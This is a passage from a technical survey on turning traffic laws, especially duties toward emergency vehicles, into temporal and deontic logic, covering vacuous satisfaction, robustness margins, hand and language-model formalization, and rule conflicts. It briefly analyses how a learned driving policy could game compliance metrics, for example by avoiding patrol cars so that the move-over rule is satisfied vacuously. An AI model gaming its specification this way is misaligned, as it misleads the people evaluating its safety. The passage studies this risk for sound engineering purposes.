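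The formula has a loophole, because *blocked* refers only to the present moment. Suppose a third driver sees the flashing lights half a mile off, ignores an empty lane for ten seconds, and reaches the 200-foot mark just as a truck fills it. *Blocked* is now true, so this driver only has to slow down. Temporal logic also has operators for the past, among them "once", written $\mathcal{O}$, which is true if something held at some earlier moment or holds now. Replacing *blocked* with

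$$\neg\,\mathcal{O}_{[0,10]}\,(\text{lights in view} \land \neg\,\text{blocked})$$

closes the loophole for anyone who had a chance to move over in the previous ten seconds.

On a two-lane road, the State of Michigan also tells drivers who cannot change lanes to give the emergency vehicle as much room as possible. The formula leaves this out, so it gives the same result for a driver who passes close to the vehicle at 45 mph and one who moves over to the center line.

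### When the lights come on too late

Suppose a patrol car is stopped on the shoulder with its lights off, and the officer switches them on when a car traveling at 55 mph is 120 feet away. *Near* becomes true immediately and *slow* is false, so the driver violates the formula before having time to brake.

The driver also could not have slowed down enough before drawing level with the patrol car. Maierhofer and colleagues assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds for an automated car and treat braking harder than 2 meters per second squared as abrupt. A car that reacted that fast and braked at that limit would reach the patrol car about a second and a half later, still doing about 49 mph.

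Lin, Xing and colleagues' measure, "time-to-comply", identifies such cases. It is the latest moment, before the planned drive breaks a rule, at which the car could still switch to a path that obeys the rule. If there is no such moment, the value is minus infinity, as it would be here for a plan made when the lights came on. If the lights had been visible from 1,000 feet, a car at 55 mph could have carried on for nearly eight seconds before braking at the same 2 meters per second squared, and still reached 45 mph by the 200-foot mark. A monitor that reports time-to-comply along with its verdict can distinguish drivers who ignored the duty from those who could not have met it.

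Alternatively, the formula can include a grace period, as in Maierhofer and colleagues' rule on following distance. When another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too small, the car behind gets three seconds to restore it. The rule's premise therefore includes the condition that no cut-in has begun within the last three seconds. The corresponding condition for Michigan would be that the lights did not come on within the last three seconds.

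A three-second grace period is too generous. A car at 55 mph covers about 240 feet in that time, so the driver in the example would be past the patrol car before the duty began, and could even have accelerated. A better formula would require something achievable during the grace period, such as starting to brake within a second. Michigan's statute requires "due care and caution" of every driver, which presumably covers the grace period, but the phrase contains no number that a formula could use.

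### Duties that never arose

The move-over formula is also true of every drive on which the car met no emergency vehicle, because in logic an "if … then" statement with a false "if" part counts as true. Satisfying a rule only because its trigger never occurred is called vacuous satisfaction. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, give the example of a rule that every request must eventually receive an acknowledgment, which a system can satisfy by never generating a request. They call vacuous satisfaction a serious problem in practice because it leads people to think that a system works.

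Published results on traffic rules appear to include an example. Maierhofer and colleagues checked recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles on German highways against their formulas. Compliance was 100% for the duty to leave an emergency lane free in congested or slow-moving traffic. They explain that the situation did not occur in the recordings, each of which lasted several seconds. The figure therefore doesn't measure whether drivers make way for ambulances. They avoided the same problem with a rule about merging traffic by leaving that rule out of the highway evaluation, since the recordings included no access ramps.

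The effect on a compliance rate can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy completes 1,000 drives, passes a patrol car on 20 of them and ignores it on 8 of those 20. The formula is true of 992 drives, or 99.2%, but the policy complied on only 12 of the 20 drives that triggered the duty, or 60%.

Finding the vacuous drives is easy. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a check with a second formula, which states that the trigger never happens:

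$$\mathcal{G}\,\neg(\text{near} \land \neg\,\text{exempt})$$

If this is true of a trace, the monitor can leave that trace out of the compliance rate.

A learned policy complicates this further, because its own choices affect whether the trigger occurs. In an example from *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026), an agent on a small grid must reach a goal, avoid holes and, if it enters a square marked "act", later visit one marked "reset". Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One goes through "act" and then "reset", and the other avoids "act". Both satisfy the formula and earn the same reward, but only the first shows that the agent will visit "reset" after entering "act".

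To tell them apart, Bacchiani imagines that visiting "reset" is impossible and checks whether the route would still satisfy the formula. If it would, the reset clause did no work on that route. The share of successful runs in which a clause did no work is its vacuity score:

$$V = 1 - \Pr(\text{the clause mattered} \mid \text{the formula was satisfied})$$

In the invented example, the move-over duty mattered on 12 of the 992 successful drives, so $V = 1 - 12/992$, or about 0.99. Patrol cars are rare, so a score this high doesn't prove that the policy avoids them. Bacchiani therefore also computes the lowest score that any policy could get while satisfying the formula at or above a chosen rate. If the actual score is well above that minimum, a different policy could have met the same threshold and tested the duty more often. For example, a driving policy that leaves the highway whenever it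 sees flashing lights never breaks the move-over law, but its record doesn't show what it would do beside a patrol car.

### How much a driver complied by

So far every verdict has been true or false, which treats a driver at 46 mph exactly like one at 80. Signal temporal logic can also return a number, called robustness, that measures the margin by which a trace satisfies or violates a formula. A positive number means that the rule was kept and a negative one that it was broken. (Conventions differ on zero. Wu and Lyu count it as compliance, which suits Michigan, where exactly 10 mph below the limit is enough.)

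The calculation starts with a margin for each predicate. For *slow* on the 55 mph road, this is $45 - v$, with the speed $v$ in mph. Wu and Lyu give the rules for combining margins:

- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smallest margin, and "or" the largest.
- "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "eventually" the largest.

Driver A passed the patrol car at 43 and then 42 mph, with margins of 2 and 3. "Always" takes the minimum margin, so the robustness of the speed requirement is 2, meaning Driver A complied with 2 mph to spare. Driver B's speeds of 52 and 51 mph give margins of −7 and −6, so the robustness is −7.

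Adding the lane requirement creates a problem because it mixes units. If Driver A was 3 feet farther from the patrol car than necessary, "and" takes the smaller of 2 mph and 3 feet. The result is 2, but it would be about 0.9 if the distance were in meters. Engineers have to put the predicates on a common scale first, which means deciding how many feet of clearance count as much as 1 mph.

Vacuous satisfaction is also a problem for numerical margins. "If near, then slow" is equivalent to "not near, or slow", and the margin of an "or" statement is the larger of its two parts' margins. The margin for "not near" is the distance beyond 200 feet. A car that never comes within 5,000 feet of a patrol car scores at least 4,800, while Driver A, who did everything the law requires, scores 2. A policy trained to maximize this margin would score higher by staying away from patrol cars than by passing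 them correctly.

In *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, Lin, Li and Althoff (2022) object that such margins ignore how vehicles move. Two cars at 43 mph both have a margin of 2, even if one is braking and the other is accelerating hard and about to break the rule. They instead simulate many possible short continuations of the drive and count how often the predicate keeps its present truth value. They rescale the result to between −1 and 1, which puts speeds and distances on the same scale. Running the simulations during a drive would take too long, so they trained a statistical model to estimate the result from the current scene. The scores depend on which continuations the engineers chose to simulate, and a simulated driver who rarely brakes hard will make some recoverable situations look worse than they are.

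## Which traffic codes have been formalized, and how much of them

None of the projects described here covers a whole traffic code. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) surveyed the field in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* and observed that researchers often start with a subset, such as the rules for highways or basic intersections. Following distance and speed limits matter on every drive, so researchers formalize them early, and a team can easily finish a project without getting to conditional duties such as responding to a siren.

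### German law, formalized by hand

Five projects from Munich show how manual formalization developed. *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (Rizaldi and Althoff, 2015) started from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that many countries have ratified. The four later projects worked mainly from the German traffic code, the StVO. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) covered overtaking. In 2020, Esterle and colleagues covered dual carriageways, and Maierhofer and colleagues covered interstates. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) added intersections.

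| Project | Logic | Rules | Who settled the legal reading | How the team checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rizaldi and Althoff, highways | Higher-order logic | 5 | The authors, using other engineers' paraphrase of the treaty | A method for proving that a checking program matches each rule |
| Rizaldi and colleagues, overtaking | Linear temporal logic | 3 | Co-authors from a robot-law center in Würzburg | Machine-checked proofs |
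| Esterle and colleagues, dual carriageways | Linear temporal logic | 6 | The authors, using court rulings | Recorded traffic in Germany and China |
| Maierhofer and colleagues, interstates | Metric temporal logic | 9 | The authors, using court rulings, a legal commentary and lawyers' advice | More than 2,500 recorded vehicles |
| Maierhofer and colleagues, intersections | Metric temporal logic | 5 | The authors, with legal support from Würzburg | More than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users |

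The total is 28 rules, several of which are versions of the duty to keep a safe distance. Only one, in the interstate set, is a duty toward emergency vehicles. Rizaldi and Althoff mention such vehicles only to exempt them from every rule except the one against causing damage.

Rizaldi and colleagues divide the work into two tasks. Codification turns the sentence into a formula, and concretization defines the predicates in terms of positions and speeds. Codification was the easy part. The StVO says that a driver who moves left to overtake must not endanger anyone behind, which becomes

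$$\mathcal{G}(\text{begin-overtaking} \rightarrow \text{safe distance to the rear})$$

Defining "begin-overtaking" took much more work. In their definition, overtaking starts when the car first touches the lane divider and ends when it is completely back in its original lane. They wrote the definitions in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and generated monitoring code from them.

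The proofs show that Rizaldi and colleagues' code detects overtaking as they defined it, but not that a court would define it the same way. Esterle and colleagues follow a German court ruling under which passing a vehicle already counts as overtaking. The difference affects the verdict when a driver pulls out dangerously, passes a truck and then stays in the left lane. Rizaldi and colleagues' detector discards this maneuver because the car never returned to its original lane, so the formula about endangering others doesn't apply.

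The two teams also disagree about when a driver has to move back to the right. The StVO says "as soon as possible". Rizaldi and colleagues require the return to begin exactly when the gap is large enough. Esterle and colleagues deliberately relaxed the rule and prohibit only an early return. A driver who stays in the left lane for a mile after passing a truck therefore breaks only Rizaldi and colleagues' version.

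Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center ran into the same difficulty when they formalized a non-trivial part of German traffic law (in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2023, *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*). They call the need for a rule's formal reading to mean the same as its legal one the "congruence problem". It matters for approval because UN regulations require developers to show that an automated car complies with local traffic rules, and formal proofs or monitoring can supply that evidence only once the rules are machine-interpretable.

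### How often human drivers break the formalized rules

Running formulas on recorded traffic tests both the drivers and the formulas. Esterle and colleagues note that a violation rate near 100% would probably indicate an error in the formalization, and their recordings helped them find mistakes in their predicates.

About 1% of vehicles at the German site and more than 2% at the Chinese site broke the zipper-merge rule, under which drivers take turns where a lane ends. Drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. The formulas encode German law, so the Chinese figures don't measure illegal driving.

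Roughly one in four lane changes left too little room for the vehicle behind, counting only the moments when the rule applied. Esterle and colleagues also divided the violations by the length of the whole recording, which gave a rate of almost zero because their formula treats a lane change as a single instant.

On German interstates, Maierhofer and colleagues found that 63% of vehicles kept a safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limit and 37% obeyed every rule tested. The safe-distance figure depends heavily on one assumption. The StVO requires enough room to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, and the team calculates this as

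$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2}{2a_f} - \frac{v_l^2}{2a_l} + v_f\,t_r$$

Here $v_f$ and $v_l$ are the speeds of the following and leading vehicles, $a_f$ and $a_l$ are their maximum braking rates, and $t_r$ is the follower's reaction time. The first term is the follower's braking distance, the second is the leader's, and the third is how far the follower travels before reacting.

If both vehicles are traveling at 30 meters per second (67 mph), the required gap is about 11 meters with the team's braking values of 10 and 10.5 meters per second squared and its reaction time of 0.3 seconds. With the one-second reaction time that Esterle and colleagues assume, the same calculation gives 32 meters. A reaction time of 0.3 seconds suits an automated car, but the drivers in the recordings were human. With a more realistic reaction time, fewer than 63% would have complied.

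The intersection study has a similar weakness. About 90% of vehicles satisfied the stop-sign rule, but most of them did so vacuously because they never passed a stop sign. The rate among drivers who had to stop must therefore be lower. Many of these drivers rolled through slowly or stopped on the line or just past it. The formula requires three seconds at a standstill less than a meter before the line, so a driver who stops completely for two seconds also violates it.

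### The German emergency corridor

The Munich sets include only one duty toward emergency vehicles, in the interstate rules. German drivers in slow traffic must leave a lane free between them before any ambulance arrives. Unlike the siren duty, this duty is triggered by slow traffic, which a car can detect without recognizing an emergency vehicle.

Maierhofer and colleagues count a car as in congestion when at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are moving at 10 km/h or less. They define slow-moving traffic the same way, but with a limit of 30 km/h. In either case, a car in the leftmost lane must drive within 10 centimeters of that lane's left edge, and cars in the other lanes must keep to the right. If the road is less than 7 meters wide, all cars must use the rightmost lane.

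The formula doesn't require the first three vehicles in each lane of a traffic jam to make room, because they never have the three slow vehicles ahead of them that trigger the duty. If a crash caused the jam, those are the last vehicles the ambulance has to get past. This gap could not have been found in the recordings, because the corridor duty never arose in them.

None of the nine interstate rules covers an approaching siren. One rule forbids stopping unless the car is in congestion or the vehicle ahead is standing still, with no exception for emergencies. A car that pulled over and stopped in light traffic to let an ambulance pass would violate that rule.

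The intersection rules don't cover emergency vehicles either, and they leave out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers. An officer's directions override both Virginia's siren duty and Michigan's move-over duty, so an engineer would have to formalize those directions before adding either duty to this set.

### Spatial logic, timed automata and translation in stages

In temporal logic, "the next lane is free" is a single predicate, and someone has to define separately how much of the lane must be empty. Work on the UK's Highway Code tries to include this geometry in the logic, and *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) does so for junctions. The paper reviews earlier work, including a project on Queensland's overtaking rules, and finds only one project that had formalized junction rules and none that had formalized the spatial aspects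 of traffic rules.

*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022), a research preview, adds the order and timing of actions. A driver changing lanes on a motorway must first check for a large enough gap, then signal, then move. The preview represents this sequence as a behavior diagram and converts it into a timed automaton, a diagram of states in which clocks can control the changes from one state to the next. It also proposes running the automata for several rules in parallel to find rules that conflict.

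McLachlan and colleagues translate in smaller steps. According to Manas and colleagues, the method turns the legal text into structured English and then into Boolean logic ("and", "or" and "not"), with diagrams called Lawmaps to show how the requirements connect. A Bayesian network, which models how probabilities depend on one another, then represents compliance and exceptions. The aim is for both engineers and lawyers to understand the result. A lawyer who can't read a temporal formula may still notice a missing exception in structured English.

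### Using language models to translate the law

Formalizing rules by hand is slow, and the work has to be redone whenever a legislature amends the law. *TR2MTL* (2024) was an early attempt to have a language model do the translation. It paired 50 traffic rules from the StVO and the Vienna Convention with formulas in metric temporal logic, then tested several models on the translation, giving them two worked examples. An early 2023 version of GPT-4 got 73% right when the examples included step-by-step reasoning and 44% when they didn't.

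Most of GPT-4's remaining errors were wrong logical connectives, which can leave a rule with no effect. One rule in the test set requires drivers to give way to pedestrians "at roundabouts and junctions". The correct formula needs "or", since no car is at both at once, and only the GPT models used it. With "and", the rule's condition is never met, so every drive satisfies the rule.

The researchers settled some of the legal questions before giving the text to the models, by replacing vague phrases with concrete ones. For example, the StVO allows drivers to go only as fast as they can while keeping constant control of the vehicle. The researchers changed this to a speed below the maximum limit, so a driver going just under the limit on black ice would comply. The test set includes emergency vehicles' right of way as an exception to other rules. The researchers intended the system as an assistant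 whose drafts a person would correct.

In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) split four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions and, instead of writing formulas, labeled each provision with tags from a list of 227 road and traffic features. A provision applies to a scene if the scene has all of the provision's tags. A provision tagged "freeway" and "fog", for example, would apply on any foggy freeway. A language model then extracts what the applicable provisions require and forbid, as ordinary text.

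The team tested the method on 5,897 recorded Chinese traffic scenarios, which reduced to 896 distinct combinations of tags. The method matched provisions to tags with an F1 score of 0.80, against 0.51 for the best alternative. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system adds wrong tags or misses right ones. The team also scored the extracted requirements by their word overlap with answers it had derived by hand. The scores were 0.73 for what a driver must do and 0.77 for what a driver must not do, roughly double those of the best alternatives.

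Word overlap is a weak measure of legal accuracy, because a requirement with the wrong speed shares nearly all its words with the correct one. Someone must also define the terms in each output sentence before a monitor can check whether it is true on a trace. But Jian and colleagues also ran the approach as an onboard monitor, and it caught cars failing to yield to emergency vehicles.

### Comparing candidate formulas as automata

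NeuroSTAR, the system that Saha and colleagues used to generate the siren formula, covers more of a single traffic code than any of the Munich projects. Language models often disagree about what a statute means, and NeuroSTAR uses these disagreements to find errors.

Two language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each run at a low and a high randomness setting, giving four generators that each write a formula for the same section of law. Comparing the formulas as text would be of little use, because two that look different can mean the same thing and one changed symbol can alter the meaning completely. NeuroSTAR instead converts each formula into an automaton, a set of states with arrows between them. The automaton reads a trace one moment at a time, follows the arrow that fits the predicates, and accepts the trace if it finishes in an approved state.

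Take two simple candidates for a siren rule:

$$A:\ \mathcal{G}(\text{siren} \rightarrow \text{stopped}) \qquad B:\ \mathcal{G}(\text{siren} \rightarrow \mathcal{F}\,\text{stopped})$$

The automaton for A has an approved state and a dead end. If the siren is on while the car is moving, the automaton enters the dead end and never leaves. The automaton for B has an approved state, "nothing owed", and another state, "stop owed". If the siren is on while the car is moving, the automaton enters "stop owed", and it returns to "nothing owed" when the car stops.

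Now suppose that the car is moving when the siren starts and has stopped by the next moment. A rejects this trace and B accepts it. NeuroSTAR finds such traces systematically. If $D_i$ is the set of traces that candidate $i$ accepts, it computes

$$U_i = D_i \setminus \bigcup_{j \neq i} D_j \qquad\qquad V_i = \Big(\bigcup_{j \neq i} D_j\Big) \setminus D_i$$

$U_i$ contains the traces that only candidate $i$ accepts, and $V_i$ contains the traces that candidate $i$ rejects but at least one other candidate accepts. If A and B are the only candidates, $V_A$ contains the trace above, and $U_A$ is empty because every trace that satisfies A also satisfies B.

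These sets can be infinite, so for the Virginia code NeuroSTAR took up to ten traces from each, none longer than ten moments, chosen to cover as many different arrows as possible. A language model then judges whether each trace fits the statute. Here it would presumably judge that the trace fits, since nobody can stop the instant a siren starts, and A's generator would get an instruction to allow it. The generators rewrite their formulas and the comparison starts again. The process ends when all the candidates mean the same, or when at least three need few corrections and the most typical of them is close in meaning to another.

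Saha and colleagues expect a language model to be better at judging one concrete drive than at writing a complete formula. The results on standard test sets support this. On the two sets from which they removed ambiguous instructions, NeuroSTAR got 96% and 100% right, compared with 93% and 97% for the same models used alone.

The method can't find a mistake that all four candidates share, because such a mistake produces no disagreement. If every generator leaves out the deadline for stopping, no trace will expose the omission. Saha and colleagues accept this risk because, in their tests, the candidates were much more likely to be right together than wrong together. Kimi K2.5 wrote half of the candidates and did all the judging, so a misreading by that model could survive both steps.

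### What NeuroSTAR did with Virginia's driving code

Traffic law is much harder to translate than the usual test material. The Virginia sections average 273 words, while the robot instructions in one standard test set average 9. Before any correction, the four generators' translations agreed in meaning 87% of the time on the robot instructions, compared with 25% on the Virginia sections.

| Stage | Sections left |
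|---|---|
| Numbered sections of the driving code | 207 |
| Relevant to automated driving | 114 |
| Studied, after setting aside six that already had hand-written formulas | 108 |
| The candidates converged | 107 |
| The formula was not trivially true | 106 |
| The formula passed the researchers' check | 89 |

The six hand-written formulas served as examples for the generators. No drive can violate a trivially true formula, so a monitor that used one would never report a violation.

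About 11% of the 106 sections contain an "until" duty like those in the siren and school-bus laws. Exceptions are more common. "Unless" appears in 23% of the sections and "except" in 30%.

### Why passing the check doesn't make a formula correct

Virginia publishes no official formulas to compare with, and checking each formula against hundreds of words of statute took too long. For each formula, Saha and colleagues instead had a program produce one of the shortest traces that the formula rejects. Two authors then judged whether the drive it described would break the law, and a third joined them if they disagreed.

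A correct formula rejects only traces that break the law, so if the rejected trace that the raters see is lawful, the formula is wrong. Passing this check is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. The formula may still reject lawful traces that nobody looked at, and it may accept unlawful ones, because the check never examines accepted traces.

If a formula for the school-bus law covers only drivers who approach the bus from behind, its shortest rejected trace shows one of them passing a loading bus. That is plainly illegal, so the formula passes a check of that trace. But a monitor using it would have missed the Waymo that passed a bus in Austin on January 12, 2026, because that car was coming from the opposite direction.

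Using the shortest trace weakens the check further. For the siren formula, that trace is a single moment in which an ambulance is approaching, no officer is present, and the car is not yet at the edge of the road. A trace that short can't show whether the formula requires the driver to wait until the ambulance has passed, or whether it sets a deadline for stopping.

Saha and colleagues say NeuroSTAR captured the "necessary temporal semantics" of the 89 sections, but one rejected trace is not enough to establish that. Some of the 17 failures are also uncertain, because the raters counted a trace as a violation only if they were sure. A correct formula could therefore fail because its trace was hard to interpret.

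### Missing predicates

For Virginia, Saha and colleagues used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compile a list of 352 predicates from the driving laws. NeuroSTAR sends back any formula that uses a predicate not on the list. This stops the generators from inventing terms, but they also can't express distinctions that the list lacks. Saha and colleagues call this the main limitation of their results.

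Virginia's law on aggressive driving, § 46.2-868.1, describes several kinds of conduct, including speeding, following too closely and ignoring lane markings. NeuroSTAR reduced it to

$$\mathcal{G}\,\neg\,\text{aggressive driving}$$

This is true to the law in a sense, but it leaves whoever computes the predicate to decide what counts as aggressive. It would also do well on the researchers' check, since its shortest rejected trace is one moment of aggressive driving, which any rater would call a violation.

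The list also has no predicates for many of the distances and speeds in the code, or for the roads and counties that some sections name, so formulas often omit these details even though conditional duties depend on them. Virginia's rule against following an emergency vehicle too closely can't be formalized without a predicate for being within 500 feet of one. Michigan's move-over law can't be fully formalized without a predicate for driving 10 mph below the limit, the part that distinguishes it from Virginia's.

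Comparing the automata doesn't reveal the gap, because all four generators work from the same list and so lack the same words. Someone has to read the statute alongside the list to find the gap, which is much of the work the automation was supposed to save.

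## Exceptions and conflicts between rules

A car is waiting at a red light, just behind the stop line, with a curb to its right and a solid line to its left. An ambulance comes up behind with its siren on. The driver can make room by pulling forward past the stop line or by moving left across the solid line, and in no other way. Three duties are involved, and an engineer might simply require all of them at once:

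$$\mathcal{G}(\text{red} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{past stop line}) \,\land\, \mathcal{G}\,\neg\,\text{over solid line} \,\land\, \mathcal{G}(\text{ambulance behind} \rightarrow \mathcal{F}_{[0,10]}\,\text{room})$$

If the light stays red for the whole ten seconds, no drive satisfies this formula:

| The driver | Stop line | Solid line | Making room | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | kept | kept | broken | false |
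| Pulls forward | broken | kept | kept | false |
| Moves left | kept | broken | kept | false |

When rules conflict, a monitor would report a violation whatever the driver did. A planner, the part of a driving program that chooses a path, would find no path that satisfies the formula. Numerical margins don't solve the problem, because the planner would have to compare seconds of delay with feet of road marking.

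Virginia's siren statute tells drivers to pull over clear of any intersection, which counts against pulling forward into one, but it doesn't specify whether yielding to a siren takes priority over obeying a solid line.

### Rules that other rules can defeat

Lawyers deal with such clashes by letting one rule override another, and defeasible deontic logic works in a similar way. Its deontic part has operators for obligation [O], prohibition [F] and permission [P], which are related as follows:

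$$[F]A \equiv [O]\neg A \qquad\qquad [P]A \equiv \neg[O]\neg A$$

An act therefore can't be both prohibited and permitted. The defeasible part allows a reasoner (a program that draws conclusions from rules and facts) to withdraw a conclusion when it receives new facts. It has four ingredients:

- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless something defeats it.
- A defeater (⇝) can block a conclusion but can't establish the opposite one.
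- A superiority relation (>) lists which rule wins when two of them conflict.

The running case could look like this, where $r_4$ and its superiority over $r_1$ are assumptions made for the example:

$$\begin{aligned}
s_1 &:\ \text{ambulance with siren behind} \rightarrow \text{emergency vehicle behind}\\
r_1 &:\ \text{red light} \Rightarrow [F]\,\text{pass stop line}\\
r_2 &:\ \text{solid line} \Rightarrow [F]\,\text{cross solid line}\\
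r_3 &:\ \text{emergency vehicle behind} \Rightarrow [O]\,\text{make room}\\
r_4 &:\ \text{emergency vehicle behind} \Rightarrow [P]\,\text{pass stop line}\\
r_4 &> r_1
\end{aligned}$$

The reasoner accepts a conclusion if an applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule for the opposite conclusion loses to a stronger supporting rule. The derivation has four steps:

1. The facts are a red light, a solid line and an ambulance with its siren on. By $s_1$, there is an emergency vehicle behind.
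2. Rule $r_3$ now applies and nothing opposes it, so the driver must make room.
3. Rule $r_2$ applies and nothing opposes it, so the driver must not cross the solid line.
4. Rules $r_1$ and $r_4$ both apply and contradict each other. Since $r_4$ is stronger, the driver may pass the stop line.

The driver may now lawfully pull forward. Without the ambulance, $r_4$ would not apply and the prohibition on passing the stop line would stand. If the engineer left out $r_4 > r_1$, the reasoner would accept neither the prohibition nor the permission.

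Now suppose a pedestrian is on the crosswalk ahead. A defeater could block the permission, but it would not restore the prohibition, because $r_4$ still applies and beats $r_1$. To restore the prohibition, the engineer has to write a full rule, "pedestrian ahead ⇒ [F] pass stop line", and rank it above $r_4$.

With that rule added, the driver must make room, must not pass the stop line and must not cross the solid line. This is the original conflict again, but the reasoner doesn't detect it because no two of these conclusions are direct opposites. It could detect the conflict only if someone added the fact that making room here requires passing the stop line or crossing the solid line.

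### The Queensland overtaking experiment

Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, applied this logic to the Australian state's overtaking rules. Rule 140 prohibits overtaking unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. They encode it as a prohibition, a permission and a priority:

$$\begin{aligned}
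r_{140} &:\ \Rightarrow [F]\,\text{overtake}\\
r_{140exc} &:\ \text{clear view} \land \text{can overtake safely} \Rightarrow [P]\,\text{overtake}\\
r_{140exc} &> r_{140}
\end{aligned}$$

The first rule has no conditions, so the prohibition is the default. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2023) give a worked example in *Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules*. A simulated car is passing a long vehicle that is about to turn right. At the moment they examine, the facts don't include a clear view, so the reasoner prohibits overtaking. When they add that fact, the reasoner permits it.

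This default is cautious for overtaking, because a car that can't establish that its view is clear isn't permitted to overtake. But it is incautious for a conditional duty, because if the car fails to establish that an ambulance is behind it, $r_3$ doesn't apply and the car has no duty to make room.

The team wrote 694 database queries by hand to find out which facts hold, and ran the relevant ones on simulator data for every twentieth of a second. A maneuver is illegal if any moment in it is prohibited. In an 11.1-second example divided into 222 moments, the car broke the rules at only one, 5.9 seconds in. Because the system judges each moment separately, it would need an additional mechanism to handle a duty with a deadline, such as making room within ten seconds.

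The team tested the system on 40 simulated maneuvers, 16 of them clearly legal or illegal and 24 borderline. Thirty-two licensed drivers, including eight driving trainers, watched videos and judged whether the maneuvers were legal. They agreed with the system on about 85% of the clear cases and 59% of the borderline ones. Their reasons for judging a maneuver illegal matched the system's at almost the same rates. The two papers report the same figures and appear to describe a single experiment.

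The figures combine the trainers with the 24 ordinary drivers, so they don't show how often the experts agreed with the system. Some participants, including trainers, wrongly called a maneuver illegal because the car passed on the left, which is lawful in Queensland.

Bhuiyan and colleagues take agreement near 50% as a sign that the borderline cases were indeed borderline. On that reading, the system could hardly have failed this part of the test. They created these cases by setting quantities close to a threshold, such as a gap of 9 or 11 meters where the safe distance was 10. The answers therefore depended more on vague terms such as "safe" than on exceptions, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well the superiority relation works.

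### Writing the exception into the temporal formula

An engineer can also stay within temporal logic and make the exception part of the rule. Manas and Paschke (2022), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, did this for a red light with an emergency vehicle behind, citing German law and the Vienna Convention. They start from the ordinary rule:

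$$\mathcal{G}\big((\text{at intersection} \land \text{red}) \rightarrow (\text{behind stop line} \land \text{stopped})\big)$$

Then they add an alternative to the conclusion:

$$\mathcal{G}\big((\text{at intersection} \land \text{red}) \rightarrow ((\text{behind stop line} \land \text{stopped}) \lor (\text{priority vehicle behind} \land \text{past stop line}))\big)$$

The formula for a traffic rule can be represented as a tree, with operators at the branching points and predicates at the ends. An engineer can then add an exception as a new branch without changing the rest.

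The new formula accepts a car that pulls forward for the ambulance. It also accepts one that stays where it is and blocks the ambulance, because the first alternative is still true. The exception therefore permits the driver to make way but doesn't require it. Manas and Paschke nevertheless count staying put as a violation in their test, where the emergency vehicle keeps to its recorded path and hits the car. The formula they print would not catch this. A version that does require making way needs two parts:

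$$\mathcal{G}\big((\text{red} \land \neg\,\text{ambulance behind}) \rightarrow (\text{behind stop line} \land \text{stopped})\big) \,\land\, \mathcal{G}\big((\text{red} \land \text{ambulance behind}) \rightarrow \mathcal{F}_{[0,10]}\,\text{room}\big)$$

This version suspends the red-light rule completely while the ambulance is behind the driver, so the driver could cross the whole junction. The exception also ends once the ambulance has passed, so a driver who pulled forward a few feet is then past the line at a red light and violates the first part. Fixing either problem requires more conditions.

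Manas and Paschke tested two exceptions, the one for emergency vehicles and one for stopping for a pedestrian when the light is green. They tested each in one scenario where the car followed the exception and one where it did not. They edited the violation scenarios by hand because recorded data rarely contain such situations. Evaluating a rule took about 2.7 seconds on average, so they suggest running the check only when an emergency vehicle or a pedestrian is present.

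The number of exceptions is a bigger obstacle than the speed. In principle, every combination of duties that can conflict needs its own clause. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) write that listing them all in advance is cumbersome and often intractable. They prefer to rank the rules and let the car resolve conflicts as they arise.

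### Ranking the rules

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the ranking system they used for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that scores how badly each possible outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. For a speed limit, the score could be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess speed.

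The rules have priorities, but some pairs may remain unranked. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule on which $x$ does worse, there is a more important rule on which $x$ does better:

$$x \lesssim y \iff \forall r\,\big[\,r(x) > r(y) \Rightarrow \exists\, r' > r:\ r'(x) < r'(y)\,\big]$$

Suppose that making room ranks above both line rules, that neither line rule ranks above the other, and that pulling forward and moving left make room equally well. Both moves are then better than waiting, but neither is better than the other, because each breaks a rule that the other keeps and no more important rule separates them. Censi and colleagues regard this as useful freedom for whoever builds the car. The method always leaves the planner at least one option, because the car has to choose an outcome even if all of them are bad.

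Engineers can refine a rulebook without reversing any existing preference by ranking two unranked rules or adding a new rule at the bottom. Adding a rule higher up can reverse some preferences. If a state creates a new duty toward stopped vehicles that belongs in the middle of the order, engineers have to recheck the old preferences.

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, rank every rule. With $N$ rules, and $k_i = 1$ if the car keeps rule $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, an option's rank is

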